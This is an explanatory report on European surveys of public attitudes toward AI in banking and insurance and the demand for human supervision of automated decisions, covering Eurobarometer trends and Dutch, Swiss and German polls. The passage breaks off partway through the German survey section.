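# Public attitudes toward AI and the demand for human supervision in finance: what European surveys show

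## What do these surveys ask about, and who runs them?

Banks, insurers and investment firms in Europe use artificial intelligence (AI) to catch fraud, judge loan applications, set premiums and answer customers' questions. The European Commission began polling citizens about robots in 2012 and later asked about AI too. More recently, central banks, commercial banks, trade associations and consultancies have surveyed the public in the EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland about AI and money. Many of these surveys ask, in some form, whether a person should stay in charge. Human supervision, which lawyers tend to call human oversight, means any arrangement in which a person can watch, correct, approve or overturn what an AI system does.

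The EU's 2024 AI Act defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Specialists still disagree about borderline cases. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, a newsletter article by banking supervisors, note that it is unsettled whether the Act covers logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method and a standard way of producing credit scores. Most members of the public have never heard of logistic regression, and the "AI" they answer survey questions about is even vaguer than the Act's definition.

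### What AI does in a bank or an insurer

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for the EU's banks, reports in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI by September 2025. Banks use some of this AI for office work that customers never see, such as summarising documents, taking minutes and writing code. The public surveys mostly concern the uses that affect a customer's account, premium or loan.

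Fraud detection is the use of AI in finance that customers meet most often, usually without noticing. A model scores each payment by comparing its amount, timing and recipient with the customer's habits and with known frauds. If the score passes a threshold, the bank holds the payment or raises an alert. A lower threshold stops more thefts, but it also stops more honest payments by mistake. Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, names these mistakes, called "false positives", as a worry in Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026).

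Credit scoring means estimating from data how likely someone is to repay a loan. The model learns from data on past borrowers, for whom the bank already knows whether they repaid. A common design is the decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the income above a certain sum? did the applicant miss a payment last year?) that sorts people into groups with different default rates. Modern systems combine hundreds of such trees. Drawing on workshops with 13 banks, Singh and colleagues found that the banks mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring, and that none let a model keep learning by itself once it was in service. The Dutch central bank (DNB) and the Dutch markets authority (AFM) write in *The impact of AI on the financial sector and supervision* that AI can assess people with little or no credit history, whom a bank might otherwise turn away, but can also copy the bias in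 old records.

Insurers use similar models to predict claims and set premiums. DNB and AFM explain that behavioural pricing bases the premium on the customer's own behaviour, which may include how they click through the insurer's website. Cautious customers then pay less towards the accidents of reckless ones. The two authorities also see a danger to solidarity, because insurance works by spreading risk across different kinds of people.

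Chatbots and voicebots answer routine questions, while other tools help call-centre employees handle requests. The EU's insurance and pensions authority, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries about generative AI, which produces text or images. Customer-facing tools such as chatbots made up 36% of the uses insurers reported, and most of those were still being trialled.

Robo-advice is investment advice or portfolio management produced by software. Customers fill in a questionnaire about their age, savings, goals and how large a loss they could bear. The program then proposes a mix of funds and, if the customer pays for management, trades to keep the mix on target. Much of this software uses fixed rules instead of machine learning, though few customers could tell which.

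The newest AI tools are agents, which carry out steps themselves, such as moving money, instead of only answering questions. The Euro Banking Association (2026), an industry body, describes five uses, including an agent that manages a company's cash flow and another that guides new customers through identity checks. How common agents appear to be depends on what a survey counts. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that only 84 of the 957 uses of generative AI in the EIOPA survey involved agents, and most of those were at an early stage. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52% of financial firms had adopted them, but its sample is worldwide, includes many young technology companies, and counts a firm with one pilot project as an adopter.

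### One loan application, four places for a person

Suppose a self-employed carpenter applies for a €15,000 loan through her bank's app. The software checks her identity, reads a year of account movements and fetches her credit record. The model puts her chance of default at 11%. The bank's limit is 8%, so it refuses the loan. She had one bad quarter because she broke her wrist, but the model has no input for injuries.

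With a human in the loop, a loan officer must approve the result before it takes effect. The officer sees the file, may call the carpenter about the bad quarter, and can overturn the model's rejection. The carpenter doesn't have to request this review, but she waits longer for her answer, and the bank pays for the officer's time. The review is useful only if the officer really judges the case. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), cites European guidelines under which a person who routinely applies the machine's output, with no actual influence on the result, does not count as human involvement.

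With review on request, a member of staff considers a case only after the app has decided it, and only if the customer asks. EU data protection law gives customers certain rights of this kind. The app refuses the carpenter within seconds, and she then has to know that she can ask for a review, think it worth the trouble, and find the papers about her wrist. Customers who are busy, ashamed or unsure of the language will ask less often than others, regardless of the merits of their cases. The reviewer also starts from a refusal and needs a reason to undo it.

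In the third arrangement, which the industry calls a "human on the loop", staff monitor the system as a whole rather than individual applications. They watch dashboards, like those Singh and colleagues saw at several banks, and test whether predictions still match repayments. If refusals of self-employed people suddenly doubled, staff might notice and have the model repaired, which would help later applicants but still leave the carpenter without a loan.

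The last case is human contact, where a rejected loan applicant rings the bank and a courteous employee reads out what the screen shows. The call has some value because the employee may explain the refusal or suggest a smaller loan, but it is not supervision, because nobody on the call can correct or overturn the decision.

An invented example shows how much these four kinds of supervision differ. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 40 of 1,000 applicants, and a person who reviews a file properly catches half of such errors. An officer in the loop would correct 20 of the 40 refusals. If people get a review only when they ask, and one in ten of the 40 does, four files are reviewed and two people get their loans. Monitoring helps none of the 40, but a repair that halves the error rate prevents 20 wrongful refusals in every thousand applicants after that. The telephone line doesn't correct any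 refusals. A customer thinking of her own application would rank the four differently from a regulator thinking of all applicants over ten years.

Software sometimes makes decisions about people without human involvement, which lawyers call automated decisions. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection* (2025) describes a financial firm whose algorithms rejected credit card applications from people who had shown good creditworthiness, without human oversight. The Hamburg authority fined the firm €492,000 for failing in its duties under data protection law.

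It is hard to say how often that happens. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, respondents reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI and fully autonomous decisions in only 2%. But these percentages count systems rather than decisions, and a single autonomous system that screens card payments may decide more cases in an afternoon than a bank's loan officers do in a year.

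Banks also combine these arrangements. Singh and colleagues report that banks aim for more human validation where the risk is higher, and the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), also advises matching oversight to risk. A bank might let software approve small loans, send doubtful applications to an officer and monitor all the decisions. Researchers at the Berlin institute HIIG, who studied lending, conclude that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. Merkeviciute wants people to check credit assessments at many points in the process, not only at the end. The Euro Banking Association uses the phrase "human in command" for staff who keep the right to decide on critical actions by AI agents. A person who tells an interviewer that she wants "human oversight" of AI in banking could therefore mean any of these arrangements, including the telephone line.

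### Several attitudes under one word

"Trust in AI" is just as broad a term. Deloitte's *Trust in generative AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,760 people in the Netherlands as part of a larger European survey, asked about the parts of trust separately.

Deloitte measured trust in the technology's performance by asking, in separate items, whether people think generative AI produces accurate results and reliable ones. The matching item on trust in institutions, which is a belief about their motives and competence, concerns whether businesses will use the tools "responsibly". The two kinds of trust can differ. The carpenter may think the scoring model is accurate but suspect her bank of using it to sell her a more expensive loan, or she may like her bank and think its chatbot is useless. DNB's *Trust in financial sector increases* (2026) describes a separate yearly survey of trust in banks, insurers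 and pension funds, which may or may not carry over to the AI those institutions use.

Expected benefit is a separate question, and it matters who is supposed to benefit. Deloitte asked respondents whether generative AI can improve companies' products and, separately, whether its effective use will benefit society. Someone can agree with the first and doubt the second. Neither item measures whether respondents expect to benefit personally, for example through a cheaper mortgage.

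Willingness to use AI concerns what people do, or expect to do, and need not follow trust. Someone whose bank branch has closed may use a chatbot they distrust, while someone who trusts robo-advice may not use it because they have no savings to invest. Survey answers about what people would do are stated preferences, meaning what people say they want rather than what they choose when the choice has real consequences.

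Readers of surveys easily mistake the wish for rules or supervision for distrust. People who trust a technology may still want it supervised, and may trust it partly because it is. They can also want regulation without trusting the regulator. Deloitte also kept these attitudes separate, with one item on whether people trust the government to regulate generative AI and another on how much "the degree of human control in the final outcome" matters to them.

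Other surveys address human supervision in finance less directly. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) asked whether robots and AI require careful management. A respondent who agrees may want a law, an inspector, a human in the loop or just competent engineers. The survey also asked a more specific question, whether rules should prohibit fully automated decision-making, but only about the workplace. Respondents first heard a definition of AI with examples such as driverless cars, medical diagnosis and ChatGPT, but none from finance. Applying their answers to mortgage decisions therefore requires assuming that they would answer the same way about finance.

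### Who pays for the questions

Eurobarometer is a series of opinion surveys run for the EU institutions in all member states. The European Parliament's *What is Eurobarometer ?* dates the project to 1974, when the Commission wanted to "reveal Europeans to themselves". "Special" editions treat one subject in depth, usually at the request of a particular department. The 2024 survey on AI and work, for which 26,415 people were interviewed, covers hiring and dismissal but not lending because the Commission's employment department requested it. The institutions want to know how the public sees the matters on which they make policy, and they also like to show that the public agrees with them. The European Commission's press release for the 2024 survey, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), links the findings to the Commission's competitiveness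 plan and its spending on digital skills.

Central banks and financial regulators have a narrower concern. They supervise the firms that use AI, and a bank can fail if its customers lose faith in it. NL Times' *People in the Netherlands are wary of AI* (2024) reports that DNB and the AFM surveyed more than 2,200 people, asking separately about AI in general and AI at financial institutions. They also asked whether people knew what their own bank did with AI. That question measures knowledge, but it helps in interpreting attitudes, because people probably don't hold firm opinions about a practice they have never noticed. Regulators also survey firms, as the Bank of England did, but those surveys count systems and controls and don't measure what customers want.

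Banks run these surveys to help them design and sell products. The online bank bunq polled consumers in several countries, and its *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* ties the findings to Finn, the assistant in bunq's app. A bank has much more reason to ask whether customers prefer its tool to a general chatbot than whether they would rather have their local branch reopened. Banking associations want to persuade legislators as well as customers, so they are more interested in questions about regulation.

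Some surveys come from technology and service firms that sell to banks. Deloitte says its survey aims partly to build its "reputation and eminence" on trust and AI and to support conversations with clients. *From curiosity to confidence*, by Solaris, which supplies banking services to other brands, presents consumers' wishes as a route to competitive advantage. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, commissioned a survey of 1,004 people on AI in finance. Its president, Ralf Wintergerst, says in aidaq's *25% want AI to make decisions about their personal finances* that many consumers still need convincing of the benefits. He has AI to promote and treats reluctance as a problem to overcome, whereas a regulator might read the same answers as a sensible request for safeguards.

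A commercial survey can still be accurate. Several contain the only questions anyone has asked the public about a particular financial task, and a company launching a product may ask about it more concretely than a ministry would. A sponsor's commercial interest shows mainly in what it leaves out and which figure it puts in the headline. Sampling and wording cause problems in publicly and privately sponsored surveys alike.

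## How do Europeans view AI and automation in general?

Eurobarometer is the longest record of what Europeans think about machines that do human work. Its surveys have covered robots, AI at work, AI in science, and digital services, mostly through face-to-face interviews with more than 26,000 people per survey. In all of them, most Europeans have approved of the technology in general, and even more have wanted it managed carefully. Approval is lower when people are asked about its use in decisions about a person, such as who gets a job.

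### Robots first, then AI

The series began in February and March 2012 with a survey on robots. Interviewers asked people whether they had a "very positive, fairly positive, fairly negative or very negative view of robots". Statista's *Opinion in the United Kingdom (UK) towards robots* (2012) gives this wording for the 1,331 British respondents. The European Commission (2012) reported that 70% of people across the EU had a positive view. The share was 88% among people with personal experience of robots and 68% among everyone else. Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012) reports that Europeans wanted robots to do work too dangerous or difficult for humans, but worried that robots would take people's jobs.

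In November and December 2014, the European Commission again asked people about robots, in a survey on "autonomous systems" that also covered driverless cars and drones. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reports that 64% of the 27,801 respondents in 28 countries had a positive view of robots, down six points from 2012. Positive views were still much more common among people with experience of robots (82%) than among those without (60%).

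Opinion of robots worsened between 2012 and 2014 even though more people were using them. Supporters of robotics had hoped for the opposite, because the gap between users and non-users seemed to suggest that opinion would improve as robots spread. According to euRobotics' *Eurobarometer survey on autonomous systems published by the EC*, one European in seven used a robot at home or at work by 2014, up from one in eight in 2012. If opinion within each group had stayed at its 2012 level, the extra users would have raised the overall positive share by less than half a point. It fell by six points because both groups became less positive. People who already liked robots were probably also more likely to buy one, so the gap doesn't prove that using robots improves people's opinion of them.

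The third survey, in March 2017, covered digitisation and automation in daily life. It involved nearly 30,000 face-to-face interviews in 28 countries, according to Innovators Magazine's *Robots prove popular with Europeans*. The questions now referred to "robots and artificial intelligence" together, and 68% agreed that these were a good thing for society. Only a third, however, said they would be happy for a robot to assist them at work or bring a parcel to their home. The psychologists Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel later analysed the three surveys together, with more than 80,000 respondents. Their main result was that Europeans were growing more wary of robots (European Scientist, *Europeans are becoming more sceptical of robots*).

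Special Eurobarometer 554, the survey on AI and work, followed seven years later. The polling company Verian interviewed people aged 15 and over in all 27 member states between 25 April and 22 May 2024. In most countries, interviewers followed random routes to households and chose one resident at random. The result is meant to be a probability sample, in which each member of the population has a known chance of selection. With more than 26,000 interviews, sampling error alone should move an EU-wide figure by less than one percentage point in either direction. The Commission published the results in February 2025, and the press often treats them as opinion from that year.

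| Fieldwork | Subject of the questions | Favourable view | "A good thing for society" | Need careful management | "Steal" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Mar 2012 | Robots | 70% | 76% | 91% | 70% |
| Nov–Dec 2014 | Robots | 64% | 72% | 89% | 70% |
| Mar 2017 | Robots and AI | 61% | 68% | 88% | 72% |
| Apr–May 2024 | Robots and AI | 62% | 63% | 84% | 66% |

The last three columns show the share who agreed with a statement. The 2012 entries in these columns are calculated from the 2014 results and the changes printed beside them in Juretzki's *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*, a set of Commission slides. Most of the 2017 entries are calculated the same way from the changes printed in the 2024 report.

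The 2024 question on the favourable view asked about the use of robots and AI "in the workplace", and Eurobarometer labels it a modified trend. Someone may welcome a robot in a car factory and still dislike robots in general, so the change from 61% in 2017 to 62% in 2024 is not evidence that the earlier decline had stopped. The statements in the other columns changed less. Their subject widened from robots to robots and AI in 2017 and then stayed the same. However, respondents in 2024 first heard a definition of AI that mentioned ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2017, and the sample no longer included the British.

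The "good for society" column is therefore better evidence of a trend than the figures for favourable views. Agreement fell from each survey to the next, by 13 points in total.

Agreement that the technology needs careful management also fell, from 91% to 84%, but the other answers don't suggest that Europeans are growing more relaxed. Between 2017 and 2024, agreement fell by five points for the statement that robots and AI are good for society, by four for the need for careful management, by six for the claim that they steal jobs, and by eight, to 66%, for the prediction that more jobs will disappear than appear. Because agreement fell for both the favourable statement and the three expressing concern, the answers don't show a clear shift toward either relaxation or alarm. Perhaps people in 2024 were less willing to agree with whatever an interviewer read out, a known weakness of agree-or-disagree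 questions. The demand for careful management remains close to a consensus. In 2024, 51% agreed "totally" and only 12% disagreed.

Positive views fell more sharply on another set of questions. In 2024, 62% thought that the most recent digital technologies, including AI, had a positive impact on the economy, down 13 points from 2017. The share was 56% for society, down eight points, and 62% for people's own quality of life, down five. Eurobarometer again cautions that wording had been added to the question since 2017, so some of the drop may be due to that change.

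These figures are also easily misreported. Verian's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the pollster's own commentary, presents the 62% as people who believe AI benefits the economy. But respondents had heard a definition of digital technologies that included smartphones, laptops and video calls, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 62% had AI in mind. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, a feature on the EU's official data portal, data.europa.eu, handles this better by separating the questions on robots and AI from those on digital technologies more broadly.

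### From safety to dismissal

When asked about AI in general, respondents can imagine any use. The 2024 survey also asked whether people viewed each of eight specific uses at work positively or negatively. The questions were about "digital technologies, including Artificial Intelligence", and all respondents answered them, including pensioners and students.

| Use in the workplace | Positive | Negative |
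|---|---|---|
| Improving workers' safety and security | 67% | 25% |
| Allocating tasks, managing schedules and shifts | 49% | 44% |
| Collecting, processing and storing workers' personal data | 44% | 49% |
| Gathering additional information on job applicants | 43% | 50% |
| Selecting job applicants | 36% | 57% |
| Assessing workers' performance | 36% | 57% |
| Monitoring workers | 31% | 63% |
| Automatically firing workers | 16% | 78% |

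Improving workers' safety ranks first by a wide margin. The item is hard to object to because it describes a benefit to workers. A quarter of respondents still objected, possibly because they thought of cameras.

Europeans are almost evenly split on using AI to allocate tasks and shifts. A bad rota is annoying, but workers can complain, swap a shift or wait for next month's. Opinion is similarly divided on AI handling personal data, with slightly more people against it than for it.

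The two items on job applicants allow the clearest comparison in the list because they affect the same people and differ only in the software's role. Approval is 43% when the software gathers information about applicants and 36% when it selects among them. A recruiter still has to choose after receiving information, but may have little left to do after receiving a selection. The seven-point drop fits the idea that people mind software more as it moves from informing a decision to making one. This is only a hint, because the question did not specify whether a recruiter confirms the selection, and gathering information on applicants was already unpopular.

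The figures for performance assessment are the same as those for selection, 36% to 57%. An assessment can lead to anything from a talk with the boss to a lost bonus, and respondents had to guess which was meant.

Europeans seem to weigh privacy and who benefits from a technology, as well as how much harm a mistake could do. Monitoring workers decides nothing by itself, yet fewer people accept it than accept the use of software in hiring, and 28% view it very negatively. Hiring software judges an applicant once, while monitoring continues all day and benefits hardly anyone but the employer.

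Automatic dismissal draws by far the strongest opposition. Only 16% view it positively, and 54% view it very negatively, about twice the share for monitoring. Losing a job is the most serious consequence in the list, but this is also the only item that includes the word "automatically", so it combines higher stakes with the removal of the human. The survey didn't ask about software that proposes a dismissal for a manager to approve, so the 78% negative response doesn't show how much of the opposition human approval would remove.

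Familiarity may also explain part of the pattern. In the same survey, people with a present or past job said whether digital technologies had ever done such things at their workplace. Thirty per cent said yes for enforcing safety measures and 29% for managing schedules, the two uses people approve of most. Only 18% said yes for hiring and 21% for assessing performance. Monitoring is again an exception, since 24% had encountered it but few liked it. Most people who judged hiring software had never knowingly encountered it, and a first experience could change their minds in either direction.

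Approval also varies with age, education and financial security. Of those aged 15 to 24, 74% view robots and AI at work positively, against 54% of those aged 55 and over. The share is 71% among people who stayed in education until 20 or later, and 42% among those who left by 15. It is 66% among people who rarely have trouble paying their bills, and 48% among those who usually do. This last gap would matter in finance, because people who struggle with bills are also the most likely to be refused credit when a model assesses them.

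The groups more sceptical of AI are less likely to consider rules for digital technologies at work important. Eurobarometer asked how important five such rules would be for handling the technologies' risks and benefits. Protecting workers' privacy came first (82%), followed by involving workers in the choice of technology (77%), more transparency where software helps with personnel decisions (75%), prohibiting fully automated decision-making (74%) and limiting automated monitoring (72%). People under 55 rated every rule as important more often than older people did, and the well educated did so more often than those who left school early (82% against 60% for transparency). Those who knew how their employer used the technology were much more favourable to robots and AI at work and also more likely to consider the rules important.

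Respondents with little schooling may have found the questions remote from their lives and answered them less firmly, which would explain some of this difference. Still, the pattern is evidence against treating support for rules as a sign of hostility to AI. An educated 30-year-old who uses AI every day is a more typical supporter of rules than a pensioner who avoids it.

### Do most Europeans want AI to make decisions at work?

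According to a European Commission press release of 13 February 2025, "a majority supports using robots and AI to make decisions at work".

No item in the questionnaire measures such support directly. The closest is a statement that robots and AI "can be used to make accurate decisions in the workplace", with which 53% agreed and 38% disagreed. This measures what people think the technology can do. A person may think that a speed camera measures accurately and still not want it to hand out driving bans. The word "accurate" also makes it easier to agree, because respondents only have to concede that some good decisions are possible. The statement also leaves unclear whether the machine decides or a manager decides with its help.

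The official Eurobarometer infographic may explain the misreading. It lists "Making accurate decisions" (53%) among the uses of digital technologies that Europeans view positively, between safety (67%) and task allocation (49%). The 67% and 49% come from questions about approval, but the 53% comes from a different question, about agreement. Listing the three figures together makes agreement that the technologies are capable look like approval of their use.

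According to the same press release, the careful management that respondents want is "to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace". But the statement that 84% agreed with doesn't include a purpose or refer to the workplace. Privacy and transparency come from the questions about rules, where they scored 82% and 75%.

Europeans were more wary when asked directly about automated decisions. Nearly three-quarters (74%) said it was important to prohibit fully automated decision-making at work, including 40% of all respondents who called it "very important", while 19% thought it unimportant. Since 53% said AI can decide accurately, at least 27% must have given both answers. Those two answers are consistent with roughly the view that software can draft a decision but a person should make it.

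The 74% also needs careful interpretation because respondents rated each of the five rules separately. They could call all of them important without having to choose between them, and most rules got similar marks. The infographic also replaces "important" with "support" and "prohibiting" with "banning". The figure would probably have been lower if interviewers had mentioned that a ban might slow down hiring or rule out a harmless automatic step, such as filtering out incomplete applications.

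### Trust, use and regulation since 2024

In September and October 2024, the European Commission also asked about AI in scientific research, as part of Special Eurobarometer 557. *Do Europeans trust science?*, an article in the Commission's research magazine, reports that 38% trust research and discoveries made with the help of AI. According to Verian, only 25% distrust such research, while 35% chose the middle answer, neither trusting nor distrusting it. Most Eurobarometer questions on AI offer no middle answer, so respondents who are unsure must lean one way or volunteer that they don't know. Some of the majorities in the workplace survey may therefore include many people without a firm view.

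Half of the respondents agreed that AI in science would advance discoveries and help with problems such as climate change and disease, while only 16% disagreed. More people expected benefits than trusted the results. Most respondents did not feel informed about the risks (64%) or benefits (62%) of using AI in scientific work. Over half (55%) expected AI to have a positive effect on the way people live in the next 20 years, while 35% expected a negative one.

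The European Commission's yearly surveys on the Digital Decade, its programme of digital targets for 2030, cover everyday services. *The Digital Decade 2025* (2025), also known as Special Eurobarometer 566, is based on interviews with 26,319 people between 18 February and 16 March 2025. It found that 73% felt the digitalisation of daily public and private services made their lives easier, the same share as a year before, while 23% felt it made them harder. Views differed by age even more than in the workplace survey, with 89% of the youngest group finding life easier, compared with 57% of those aged 55 and over. Among people who never go online, 24% found life easier.

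When the same survey asked what public authorities should do about digital technologies, 89% of respondents considered it important that people receive "proper human support" during the digital transformation. This tied for first place with research into more secure technology. A librarian who helps a pensioner log in to her bank would meet this wish, so the figure is evidence of strong demand for human contact and practical help. It does not show whether people want humans to supervise automated decisions.

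The latest survey in the series, Special Eurobarometer 572, was conducted in February and March 2026. MaltaToday's *Malta has EU’s highest use of generative AI* reports a stratified random sample of 26,494 people aged 15 and over. The survey presented two competing positions on regulation, quoted in The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026). Across the EU, 80% favoured the view that AI development "should be carefully regulated to ensure safety" even if its developers "face some constraints", while 15% preferred that it go ahead "with as few restrictions as possible" even if that means "some safety risks".

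This question is better than the one on careful management because regulation is more definite than management and each position comes with a drawback. The drawbacks are unequal, though, since the constraints fall on AI developers, for whom few respondents feel much sympathy, while the safety risks could fall on anyone. The 80% result shows that Europeans would accept some disadvantage to AI companies, but not whether they would accept one themselves. It also doesn't show a decline from the 84% in 2024, because the two questions are worded almost entirely differently. Some accounts overstate the minority view. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) describes the 15% as favouring development "without restrictions", which is a stronger position than the one they agreed to.

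According to the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026), 82% of respondents to the 2026 survey think the EU should reduce its dependence on foreign technology, and 58% would switch to a European provider even if it cost slightly more. The questions differ, so the 24-point gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of price, but it gives some idea of how support for a principle can shrink when people have to pay for it. No Eurobarometer question attaches a similar price to human supervision.

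By early 2026, many respondents had used generative AI themselves. HTN reports that about 40% of Europeans used it at least once a week and that 69% of users had increased their use over the past year. According to MaltaToday, 20% used it daily in their personal lives and 20% used it daily for work or study. The Brussels Times notes that half of Europeans never used it at work.

Other official figures on use differ widely. According to data.europa.eu, a 2025 survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 32.7% of people had used generative AI tools in the previous three months, with 64% among those aged 16 to 24 and 7% among those aged 65 to 74. The Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* puts the use of AI tools in private life at 59%, a figure from a separate study of digital monitoring at work. A year's growth explains some of the gap between 33% and 40%. The 59% figure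 covers "AI tools", which can be a much broader category than generative AI.

People who didn't use generative AI more were mainly worried about data and errors. The European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026), which published the first results, reports that 39% named privacy or data protection, 36% inaccurate information and 32% ethical problems or misuse. The Brussels Times gives 37% for privacy and adds that 20% cited the environmental impact. Others mentioned job losses or saw no need for the tools. These are reasons for not using a chatbot more often, so they are weak evidence of attitudes toward AI that people never choose to use, such as a fraud filter or a scoring model, which banks run regardless of customers' reluctance.

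Use of AI tools is growing, but most Europeans still want limits on developers. Seven in ten users were using the tools more than they had a year earlier, and eight in ten Europeans wanted careful regulation, so many people must belong to both groups.

### How far the answers carry over to finance

In 2025, 73% of respondents found digital "daily public and private services" helpful, and for many people these include online banking. But the question also covers everything else people do on a screen, from filing tax returns to buying train tickets, and it measures only convenience. Someone whose bank refused them a loan might still say that its app makes their life easier.

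The workplace questions are more useful because several have a counterpart in finance. Software that selects job applicants resembles software that selects borrowers. Monitoring workers is somewhat like tracking how an insurer's customers drive or click. Fraud detection, like workplace safety, protects the person whose data the system uses. If Europeans reason the same way about finance, they should welcome AI that detects fraud, hesitate over AI that monitors them and resist AI that rejects their applications.

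The order seems more likely to carry over to finance than the percentages. An employer who hires one applicant must reject the others, even good ones, whereas a bank can lend to everyone who is likely to repay. Workers know their managers and see them daily, but many bank customers have not spoken to anyone at their bank for years and may miss the human less. People who are refused a loan can often apply to another lender within the hour, while few can replace a job so quickly, which might make automated lending easier to tolerate than automated dismissal. These differences would affect attitudes in opposite ways, and only surveys that ask about finance can show which of them matter to the public.

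Support for regulating AI in general also may not carry over to finance. The 80% who wanted careful regulation in 2026 were thinking about the development of AI, probably with ChatGPT or deepfakes in mind, whereas banks and insurers already work under dense rules and permanent supervision. A respondent could want strict new laws for AI developers but consider the existing ones sufficient for a mortgage lender, or could distrust banks enough to want strict new laws for both.

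One solid use of the Eurobarometer figures in finance research is checking whether other surveys' samples represent the public. Banks and trade associations often survey members of online panels, who are probably more at ease with technology than the average citizen. Eurobarometer's interviewers also reach people who never go online. If a bank's poll from early 2026 found that 70% of its respondents used generative AI every week, against about 40% in the EU as a whole, that difference would be directly relevant to attitudes toward AI, and the poll's figures on trust in AI would deserve less weight.

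## What do people think of AI in banking and insurance?

Support for AI in finance is weaker than support for AI in general. In a Dutch survey, most people were neutral or had no opinion. In Switzerland, there were about as many supporters as sceptics. In Germany, a majority called AI in finance an opportunity, but about half of the same respondents ruled out using it themselves. The sponsors asked different questions, so each percentage should be read alongside the wording of its question.

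### The Netherlands: few people know what their bank does

The Dutch central bank and markets authority asked the same 2,200 people about AI in general and about AI at financial institutions, so their survey comes closest to testing whether finance is a special case. NL Times reported in April 2024 that 22% were negative about financial institutions using AI, while 15% were negative about AI in general. A seven-point gap would rarely arise by chance in a sample of that size.

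NL Times called the Dutch "wary" in its headline, which is a little strong. A slight majority were neutral or had no opinion. If 22% were negative, roughly a quarter could have been positive, so critics may not have outnumbered supporters. The newspaper also wrote that participants thought the risks outweighed the benefits, which can be true of the whole sample only if many of the neutral respondents thought so too.

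Just 6% of respondents said they had a good idea of what their bank does with AI. But DNB and AFM describe Dutch banks using it to assess creditworthiness, prevent fraud and fight cybercrime. In a 2022 European Central Bank survey, almost 60% of the significant Dutch banks said they used at least one AI model. Among Dutch insurers answering a separate EIOPA survey, the share was 56% in non-life insurance and 50% in life insurance.

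Customers also knew little about the precautions that financial institutions took. A respondent who imagined ChatGPT deciding on her mortgage was imagining something Dutch banks said they were avoiding. Dutch institutions told the two authorities that they preferred simple models, especially for risky activities, and thought it important to keep a human in the loop. One bank said it had banned everything related to generative AI.

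Many people also have few chances to notice AI in finance. AFM's *Consumentenmonitor productbezit 2024* (2024), a survey of which financial products people own, found that about a quarter of the Dutch had investments and one in ten had a consumer loan. Mortgages are more common, but most people apply for one only a few times in their lives. The AI that most bank customers deal with is therefore a chatbot or a fraud filter they never see.

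### Switzerland: an even split

The Swiss Bankers Association pays for a regular poll on the image of the country's banks. For the 18th edition, gfs.bern's *Bankenmonitor* (2026), the polling institute surveyed 1,005 eligible voters between 9 and 31 October 2025, half by dialling random telephone numbers and half through its own online panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys. The sample excludes Switzerland's many foreign residents, who also have bank accounts.

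Among about 1,000 respondents, 44% saw the use of AI in the financial industry as an opportunity, 47% saw it as a risk, and 9% were undecided. This is a statistical tie, because in a sample of this size chance could plausibly explain a gap of less than about six points between two such answers. The pollsters nevertheless conclude that the risk view slightly prevails.

The same people were much more positive about the digitalisation of finance as a whole. 65% considered it an opportunity, 21 points more than for artificial intelligence, and 29% considered it a risk. Swiss voters have used digital banking for years and 90% are satisfied with what their own bank offers, so digitalisation was more familiar to them than AI. Fewer people see digitalisation as an opportunity than in the previous edition, from 2022/2023, when 75% did.

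The pollsters also read out possible consequences of digitalisation and asked how likely each was.

| Possible consequence of digitalisation | Very or rather likely |
|---|---|
| Payments become faster and more efficient | 89% |
| The financial industry becomes fit for the future | 78% |
| AI helps banks respond better to customers' needs | 59% |
| All bank customers benefit | 58% |
| Many new jobs appear in banking | 19% |
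| Banks lose personal contact with customers | 91% |
| Banks' infrastructure becomes more vulnerable to crime | 82% |
| Automation destroys jobs | 81% |
| Online banking increases internet crime | 80% |
| Data protection suffers | 65% |
| AI models increasingly determine loan and mortgage decisions | 65% |

Only two of these items mention AI, so the 91% who expected banks to lose personal contact were not blaming AI in particular and may have been thinking of closed branches. The share expecting this loss had risen by 14 points since the previous edition, as had the share expecting more vulnerable infrastructure. Over the same period, the share who thought all customers would benefit fell from 72% to 58%.

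People can also expect a change without disliking it. A customer who no longer visits a branch, for example, may be certain that personal contact will disappear and not mind. gfs.bern writes that 65% "fear" AI models will increasingly determine credit decisions, but respondents said only that they thought this was likely, and some may welcome faster mortgage decisions. The item is still closely related to human supervision, because it shows that about two-thirds of Swiss voters expect AI models to gain power over lending.

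### Germany: an opportunity that half would not use

Two German surveys from spring 2026 seem to contradict each other. The headline result of a May survey of 3,050 residents for Postbank, a retail bank belonging to Deutsche Bank, was a clear rejection of AI in money matters. The survey was part of the bank's yearly study of digital habits. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, reported a majority in favour, based on telephone interviews with 1,004 people aged 16 and over between early March and early April.

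*KI beim Geld* (Fiedler, 2026), a trade-press article on the Postbank study, reports that 70% of respondents rejected using AI for transfers, investments or financial advice. More than half had already used AI applications, so at least a fifth of the sample had used AI but rejected it for these purposes. Three-quarters trusted personal advice more than AI in financial matters. The same proportion thought the technology was not yet mature enough for finance or was concerned about data protection. Some also worried about manipulation and a lack of transparency.

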